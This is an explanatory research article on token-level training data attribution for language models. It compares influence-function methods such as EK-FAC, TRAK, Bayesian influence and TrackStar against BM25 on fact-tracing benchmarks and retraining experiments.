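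EK-FAC makes the Hessian tractable, but scoring each training text still requires its gradient. Searching an entire pretraining corpus for one output would take about as much computation as pretraining the model. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this computation. The first keeps only the 10,000 texts that share the most distinctive words with the test text, which can discard texts related in meaning but not in wording. The second compresses the test gradients so that hundreds fit in memory at once, then compares each training gradient with all of them. Splitting the scores by position adds little computation to either method, because the training gradient is already a sum over positions.

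### A share of the gradient is not the effect of deletion

A token's score $I_t$ measures its position's contribution to the gradient. It does not estimate the effect of removing the token, because the input activation $a_t$ carries information from earlier tokens and the output gradient $\delta_t$ carries information from later losses. For example, if a model collects information about a sentence at its full stop, the full stop may get a high score even though deleting it would change little.

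Suppose a model trains on "Curie was born in Warsaw", and we want to know what supports its answer "Warsaw" to a question about Curie's birthplace. The table splits the support, in made-up units, both by position and by the loss that it comes from:

| Position | From the losses on "was", "born" and "in" | From the loss on "Warsaw" | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
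| was | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| born | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| in | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Summing each row gives the position scores, and the highest is for "in". Summing each column gives the target scores, and "Warsaw" accounts for 0.90 of the total. Both sets of scores add up to 0.95, but only the target score estimates the effect of a specific change, namely keeping the whole text but no longer training on "Warsaw" as a target.

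A low token score doesn't show that the text would have the same influence without that token. If "Curie" were deleted, the model would learn that some unnamed person was born in Warsaw, and nearly all the support for the answer about Curie could disappear. Yet the position score of "Curie" is only 0.35, and its target score is zero because no earlier token is there to predict it.

Grosse and colleagues also define separate scores for a token's two roles. For targets, they move the parameters slightly in the direction that makes the test output more likely, to $\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,\hat G^{-1}\nabla\log p(z')$, and check how much more likely each training token becomes:

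$$\text{support from target }t\approx\frac{\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},\theta')-\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},\theta)}{\alpha}.$$

Two passes through a training text give the scores of all its target tokens. A token's score as an input measures how the text's influence changes when the token's vector is scaled up or down. The input scores require two gradient computations per text.

The study compared the scores on a passage about fuel cells that supported the completion "hydrogen and oxygen" after "Water is composed of". The input score was highest for "water" and the target score was highest for "hydrogen", a result that is easier to interpret than the position scores. However, the study did not find a satisfactory way to define removing an input token. Shrinking a token's vector to zero is different from deleting the word, and such a vector may never have occurred in training.

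### Sentences and tokens in worked solutions

*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* applies these ideas to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Its method, Infra, uses EK-FAC to estimate influence on the average log probability of 100 correct answers, so it does not divide influence among parts of the output. It scores each training token as a prediction target and explicitly ignores the token's role as input. It scores sentences by deleting them, which requires a new gradient for each shortened text.

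The researchers trained a model with seven billion parameters on about 17,000 worked solutions. Many of these solutions reach the correct answer and then look for another approach, which earlier work had criticised as overthinking. In the example they tested, deleting such passages lowered the solution's influence on both mathematics and code more than deleting the passages that check for errors. Retraining without such passages lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 73.8% on a mathematics test and from 33.8% to 32.0% on a programming test. This agrees with the scores, but the drop in mathematics is 17 of 500 problems, and the shortened solutions also gave the model less text to learn from.

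The highest-scoring tokens included connecting words such as "Wait", "However" and "Therefore" in mathematics, and headings and function definitions in code. Models may learn to reason from the connecting words, but a simpler possible explanation is that large gradients inflate these words' scores. Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, warn that influence functions may overestimate the influence of tokens with large gradients. A word like "Wait" changes the direction of an argument and is often hard to predict, which tends to give it a large gradient. The retraining test removed whole passages, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

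Infra's best-known result comes from whole-example scores, which favoured hard mathematics problems and easy programming ones. Changing the mix of problems to match raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, from 10% to 20%, or three more correct answers out of 30. Programming accuracy rose from 33.8% to 35.3%, and the opposite change lowered it to 30.0%.

### Comparing losses across nearby models

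Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the Hessian with a sample of models close to the trained one. They start from the trained parameters and take small training steps with added random noise, while a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far. At each step, or draw, they record the loss on every training and test token. The influence of training token $s$ on test token $t$ is the negative covariance of their losses:

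$$\text{BIF}_{st}=-\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_s,\ell'_t).$$

If the losses on two tokens rise and fall together across the sampled models, the training token supports the test token. Suppose the training token's losses in four models are 2.0, 2.2, 1.9 and 2.1, and the test token's are 1.0, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.2. The covariance is 0.023, so the influence is −0.023, and the negative sign indicates support.

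The link to ordinary influence follows from a first-order expansion. If a sampled model differs from the trained one by $\Delta$, the two losses change by about $\nabla\ell_s\cdot\Delta$ and $\nabla\ell'_t\cdot\Delta$. Near a well-behaved minimum of the summed loss over $N$ examples, $\Delta$ has covariance $(NH+\gamma I)^{-1}$, where $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. Hence

$$-\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_s,\ell'_t)\approx-\nabla\ell_t'^\top(NH+\gamma I)^{-1}\nabla\ell_s,$$

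which is the damped influence of one token on another, divided by $N$. The method splits both sides, and its token scores add up to the score for the whole text because covariances add up.

In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, Bayesian influence linked "She" with the French "elle", "3" with "three", and "objectives" with "goals". These pairs are sensible, but they do not show that training on one word changed the prediction of the other, and the retraining tests used whole examples rather than single words. Bayesian influence matched EK-FAC on small photographs but did worse than EK-FAC on a language model with 14 million parameters. Kreer and colleagues attribute the worse result to the difficulty of sampling.

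Every draw requires a pass through all the training and test texts. With 400 training texts, 18 test items and 2,000 draws, the method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models tested, because it doesn't fit a Hessian. But for a large corpus, 2,000 passes over every text would take far more computation than the single gradient per text that EK-FAC requires. Storing the token losses from all 2,000 draws would also take about 1.6 GB if each of the 400 training texts had 512 tokens.

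The bidirectional method of Berdoz and colleagues also compares losses, but under only two nearby models, one trained towards the generated text and one trained away from it. Each training step divides each parameter's gradient by a measure of how sensitive the training predictions are to that parameter. This measure acts as a very simple Hessian with one number per parameter and ignores the interactions between parameters that EK-FAC keeps within a layer.

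Using both models improved the ranking. One training step on the three highest-ranked texts changed the probability of the generated text by 101% when the ranking used both models, 83% when it used only the model trained away from the text, and 23% when it used only the model trained toward it. If the steps were tiny, the two models' parameters would change in nearly opposite ways, and each model should produce a similar ranking. Their results differed, so ten steps are probably enough to make the first-order approximation inaccurate.

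Berdoz and colleagues say the method suits training units of any size, though their tests rank blocks of 256 tokens. The method makes two passes over the training data, which also give a loss for every token. A unit's score is the absolute change in its loss between the passes, so token scores do not sum to the block's score. If one token's loss rises by 0.3 and another's falls by 0.3, each token scores 0.3 but the pair scores zero. The method stores no training gradients, but it must repeat both passes for every new output. Their Wikipedia corpus has 230 million tokens and the blocks overlap by half, so one search takes roughly 920 million token predictions.

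### Storing compressed gradients

Someone who expects many questions about the same training data can compute its gradients once and store them. In *Token-wise Influential Training Data Retrieval for Large Language Models*, Lin, Long and colleagues (2024) present RapidIn, a system that compresses each gradient by a factor of more than 200,000 and saves it on disk or in memory. RapidIn can then search the saved gradients within minutes, and they report a speed-up of more than 6,326 times.

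At that rate of compression, the gradient of a model with seven billion parameters shrinks from 28 GB to about 140 KB, so the gradients for a million training texts would take up 140 GB. A gradient stored for a whole text cannot be divided by token later, so scoring each token of a 512-token text separately would require storing 512 gradients, or about 72 MB per text. Scoring each generated token separately takes far fewer resources, because it only requires one search per generated token.

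The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Training side | Output side | Main storage | Work for a new output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position scores with EK-FAC | Split by position | Whole | Several numbers per parameter | One gradient per training text |
| Infra, sentence scores | Split by sentence | Whole | Same as above | One more gradient per deleted sentence |
| Bayesian influence | Split by token | Split by token | One loss per token and draw | A pass over every text for each draw |
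| Bidirectional optimisation | Blocks, in the tests | Whole | Two altered models | Twenty training steps, then two passes over every text |
| RapidIn | Fixed when the gradients are stored | Whole, or one search per token | One compressed gradient per training unit | One gradient and a search |

Kreer and colleagues argue that older methods are impractical for scoring every pair of tokens because they need a separate pass for each token. This is true only of output tokens, since the target scores of Grosse and colleagues cover all the tokens in a training text at once. Scoring a 15-token output this way would take 15 altered models and a pass through the training texts with each, which is manageable for a short answer and a few hundred texts. Yu and colleagues keep the position scores but change the loss used to compute the gradients and average only the highest-scoring tokens in each text.

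## Whether token-level scores find the right training text

Token scores can highlight sensible words within a document even if they don't rank that document at the top among thousands. Researchers mostly test the ranking through fact tracing, which means finding the training texts from which a model learned a particular fact.

### Fact tracing and the BM25 baseline

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* proposed the task in 2022, along with a benchmark, FTRACE-TREX. The researchers trained mT5, a multilingual language model, to fill in names missing from Wikipedia sentences. For each fact the model learned during this training, they checked how high each method ranked the sentences that state it. If the first correct sentence has rank $r$, the method scores $1/r$, so a perfect average is 1. BM25 scored 0.78 and the best version of TracIn scored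 0.62, even though TracIn had to rank only a short list that included every correct sentence.

The researchers suspected two causes. The questions shared many words with the sentences, which helps BM25. And mT5's original training data included Wikipedia, so the model may have already partly learned many of the facts, which leaves little gradient to trace. They therefore invented facts about numbered entities, each with several names such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". On these, TracIn scored 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. *FASTTRACK* (2024) also reports that BM25 gets much worse when the wording changes.

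In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched all 365 million passages on which they had trained an eight-billion-parameter model. Their method, TrackStar, divides each parameter's gradient by its typical size, compresses the result to 65,536 numbers and applies an approximate Hessian. Part of this Hessian comes from the test questions, so that features the questions share, such as phrasing, count for less. Finally, it scales every gradient to length 1.

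For 5,415 facts, researchers checked whether the top-ranked passages stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten passages and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed.

| Ranking method | Average of $1/r$ | Passage stating the fact in top ten (%) | Change in answer's probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5 | +0.83 |
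| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5 | +0.04 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5 | +2.11 |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but much worse at finding passages that move the model towards the answer. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, even a training step on sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices. This test favours gradient methods such as TrackStar, because they estimate roughly the effect of a single training step. The step also takes place after training has finished, so the test does not identify which passages originally taught the model the fact.

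Some of TrackStar's mistakes come from adding up gradients over whole passages. When the model wrongly answered that "Présent" is an English word, one of the passages TrackStar ranked highest repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in English and All Languages" over and over. Chang and colleagues suspect that many slightly relevant statements can add up to a high score.

*DATE-LM* (2025), which benchmarks attribution methods on data selection, harmful content and facts, found that no method was best on every task. It also warns that task design can distort the comparison. According to Yu and colleagues, BM25 did worse than gradient methods on the benchmark's factual task. One reason may be that the benchmark alters documents to make tracing harder, as Schoenegger and Roth (2026) note in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*.

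### Teaching a model invented facts

Yu and colleagues argue that these benchmarks disagree because they differ in too many ways at once. They designed their own benchmark, CATT, to vary one property at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on invented facts, so the model could have learned each fact only from the documents that state it.

In the function task, each made-up function returns the same made-up answer for every input. For example, f7 always returns v7. A language model wrote documents of roughly 140 words about each function, in styles ranging from a tutorial to a test file. The test question, "The output of f7(67) is", uses a phrase and a number that none of these documents contain.

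In the routing task, each document explains how to sort one kind of object into two queues, Cedar and Birch. Only one of the object's four properties matters. The test questions use new nouns, new wording and new combinations of properties.

The researchers varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. In some versions of the function task, they also added one distractor for every document. A distractor for f7 is a single line such as "The output of g7(12) is v7". It uses the question's wording and contains the right answer, but describes a different function.

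If a fact has $N$ documents, a method's recall is the share of them that it ranks in the top $N$. A random ranking has a recall of about 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

One of the methods they tested was TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023. TRAK takes the gradient of the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and compresses it to a short vector $\phi$ by random projection. The score of a training document $z$ for a test question $z'$ is

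$$\text{TRAK}(z,z')=(1-\bar p_z)\;\phi(z')^\top\Big(\sum_i\phi(z_i)\phi(z_i)^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\phi(z),$$

where $\bar p_z$ is the average probability that the model gives to the document's tokens. The matrix in the middle stands in for the Hessian, and a positive score means support.

With 50 functions and no distractors, recall was as follows:

| Method | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
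|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers per gradient | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers per gradient | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Repetition lowers recall for TRAK and EK-FAC, but much of TRAK's collapse comes from compressing the gradients too far. The experiment also changes how often the model reads each document. Every model trained for about 1,000 steps, so it read each document 200 times when there was one per fact and four times when there were 50. With fewer readings, each document had less effect on the model, which makes it harder to find.

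Distractors reduced recall more than repetition did. Averaged across document counts, EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.59 to 0.06, and TRAK's fell to zero. TRAK's factor $1-\bar p_z$ was about 0.008 for the documents, which the model had almost memorised, and between 0.17 and 0.20 for the distractors, so TRAK gave the distractors more than twenty times as much weight. In the routing task, EK-FAC averaged 0.19, and no other gradient method exceeded 0.10.

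BM25 had an average recall of 1.00 on routing and 0.96 on functions with distractors, because names like f7 and the words for an object's properties appear in both the question and the right documents. So the benchmark is useful for exposing faults in gradient methods, but it gives no reason to use those methods instead of a keyword search.

### Why a well-learned token loses its weight

For a token with probability $p$, the usual loss $-\log p$, called cross-entropy, has the gradient $-\nabla p/p$. The negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, has the gradient

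$$-\frac{\nabla p}{p}-\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}=-\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)},$$

and hence

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}.$$

The two gradients point in the same direction, but cross-entropy shrinks the gradient of any token that the model predicts confidently. A token with a probability of 0.99 keeps 1% of its weight, while one with a probability of 0.20 keeps 80%. After training, the model often predicts the answer in a training document almost perfectly, so the token that states the fact contributes very little. The same is true of a wrong entity label once a tagger has learned it.

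Suppose a document contains "f7(648) returns v7", and the model gives v7 a probability of 0.99 and the arbitrary number 648 a probability of 0.01. If their log-odds scores are 5 and 0.1, cross-entropy multiplies each score by one minus the token's probability, giving 0.05 for v7 and 0.099 for 648, so the irrelevant token scores higher.

Yu and colleagues therefore compute the training gradients from the log-odds and leave the rest of each method unchanged. For TRAK, which already uses log-odds, they drop the factor $1-\bar p_z$. In one routing document, cross-entropy gave the highest scores to names of objects, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds, the highest scores went to the words for the outcome, and the document rose to 12th.

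Strictly speaking, the log-odds score no longer estimates the effect of deleting a document, because the model was trained with cross-entropy. It may rank documents better because the gradients come from the finished model. While the model was still learning the fact, $p$ was low and the factor $1-p$ was close to 1, so leaving the factor out gives the token roughly the weight it had then. TracIn's results fit this explanation. Its average recall on functions was 0.21 with eight checkpoints from training, compared with 0.07 for the gradient dot product in the finished model.

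Chang and colleagues found contrary evidence. When they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences with TRAK, the average $1/r$ was only 0.001. Multiplying each token's gradient by $1-p$, which restores the cross-entropy gradient, raised the average to 0.122. Log-odds gives nearly full weight to every easy token, including punctuation and stock phrases, and this noise may matter more in ordinary text. In their test on FTRACE-TREX, Yu and colleagues excluded the formatting markers around each answer, which the model predicted almost perfectly.

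### Averaging the ten highest token scores

The other remedy, averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document, deals with dilution. Yu and colleagues show the effect of both remedies on the gradient dot product in one setting, with 50 functions, 50 documents per function and distractors:

| | All tokens | Ten highest |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

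Across seven methods whose scores can be split by token, the pattern varied with the task. The averages for two of them, over all numbers of documents, were:

| Method and task | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, ten highest | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, ten highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, functions | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Dot product, functions with distractors | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
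| Dot product, routing | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| EK-FAC, functions | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC, functions with distractors | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC, routing | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Log-odds alone nearly solves the function task when there are no distractors. Adding distractors seems to make the top-token average necessary too, but much of the problem is the difference in length. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a document about 240, so averaging over all tokens favours the distractor. Summing the log-odds scores over all tokens instead gives a recall of 0.85 for the dot product and 0.99 for EK-FAC.

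The design of the documents may also help. Each one demonstrates its function on four inputs, so it usually contains the answer several times, while a distractor contains it once. Suppose every occurrence of v7 scores 1 and every other token scores 0, whichever function the text is about:

| | Document with five occurrences | Distractor with one |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 0.02 | 0.08 |
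| Sum | 5 | 1 |
| Average of ten highest | 0.5 | 0.1 |

In this example, the top-token average ranks the right document first even though the token scores don't distinguish f7 from g7. High recall on functions could therefore come partly from counting answers. Counting answers helps less on the routing task because "Cedar" and "Birch" appear in the documents for every rule. The best recall on that task is only 0.55.

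The number of tokens to keep is also hard to choose. The best number was larger for the routing task than for the function task, and a user who does not already know the right documents cannot check which number works best. Every test question has a one-token answer, so these results do not show how well the method explains a whole sentence or summary.

The computation is also slow. Scoring 5,000 documents for 200 questions with EK-FAC and two simpler gradient methods took about 39 hours on one graphics card, while BM25 takes seconds.

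### Retraining without the top-ranked texts

Yu and colleagues also tried the remedies on real facts from FTRACE-TREX. They trained a small version of mT5 on 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts that it had learned. For each method, they removed the 11,522 highest-ranked examples, which is the number that state one of the 50 facts, and retrained with eight random seeds. Models retrained on all the data got 86% of the facts right on average. Removing the examples lowered accuracy by this many percentage points:

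| Method | Original score | Ten highest only | Log-odds only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | – | 40 | – |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 34 | 44 | 46 |
| Gradient dot product | 7 | 12 | 22 | 23 |

This is the best evidence for log-odds, because it measures what the model loses and does not depend on invented facts. The gain for TRAK is nearly fivefold. The evidence for selecting tokens is much weaker. With log-odds, keeping only the ten highest scores changes the result by at most six points, sometimes for the worse. The training examples are single sentences, so they contain less irrelevant text to dilute the score than long documents would.

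Removing every example that states one of the 50 facts lowered accuracy by 9 points. Removing BM25's selection, which contained 76% of those examples, lowered it by 15 points. EK-FAC with both remedies selected only 28% of them, yet removing its selection lowered accuracy by 46 points.

Part of that drop comes from damage to related knowledge. After the EK-FAC removal, accuracy also fell by 14 points on other facts of the same kinds, compared with 1 point after removing the examples that state the 50 facts. Yu and colleagues attribute this to some of the top-ranked examples, from which the model learns the usual pattern of answers for a relation. Accuracy still fell about three times as much on the 50 facts as on related ones, so the ranking is partly specific to the 50 facts.

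A large accuracy drop therefore does not mean that a method found the texts someone would cite as sources. BM25 is the place to start for finding a passage that states the fact. Log-odds influence is worth trying when the goal is to change the model's answer by removing data.

### Texts that state a fact and texts that teach it

For the tests on facts in their November 2026 evaluation, Sindlinger and colleagues removed the Wikipedia sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, along with many that mention only the rarer part. Training without these sentences lowered accuracy just slightly, from 20.5% to 17.3%. Only 261 facts met the criterion of being learned with the sentences but not without them.

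Influence functions did poorly even for facts that passed. At most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, or 35% for a model trained on a different corpus. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one part. The scores were for whole sentences, which are short, so dilution in long documents cannot be the main reason for the poor results. Some of the apparent mistakes may be real influences, since a model can guess a country from how often its name appears.

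These results agree with those of both Chang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues that a model's answer depends on much more than the texts that state it. The best method differs between studies. TrackStar did best on facts in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, but its average recall on CATT's functions was only 0.14 before the remedies. However, CATT's version of TrackStar left out the scaling based on the training optimiser and the Hessian built partly from test questions.

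In the other November study, Schoenegger and Roth measured how much twelve attribution methods agree, using 35 fine-tuned models. For pairs of training texts, they used one method's scores to predict which text another method would rank higher. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same type, such as two gradient methods, and did not exceed 65% between gradient methods and word overlap.

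The study does not test which methods are right, and its version of BM25 compares texts indirectly, by their similarity to the rest of the training data. Still, the low agreement suggests that using a word search to shorten the list before computing influence, as Grosse and colleagues did, could remove texts that would have had high influence scores.

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic doubt. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites its finding that a large influence score can go with a negligible change in what a model does. The retraining results on FTRACE-TREX partly answer this doubt, because removing thousands of high-scoring examples clearly changed the model's answers, but they don't show that any single high score is meaningful. A method from the 2025 paper, which compares the model's internal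 states at the last token of each text, did worse than most gradient methods on CATT's functions, with a recall of 0.10, or zero with distractors.

Kowal and colleagues attribute the problem to the test loss. They argue that measuring influence on one output favours training texts with similar wording, even if the user cares about a broader behaviour such as flattery. They instead measure influence on the strength of the model's internal signal for that behaviour.

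They tried this on four data sets in which half the examples contained something harmful or wrong, such as bad medical advice. Removing the examples this method ranked highest and retraining made the model less malicious than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions, and took about the same amount of computing. The method may suit behaviours that appear in many different wordings, but tracing one wrong name or date still requires a score for that particular output.
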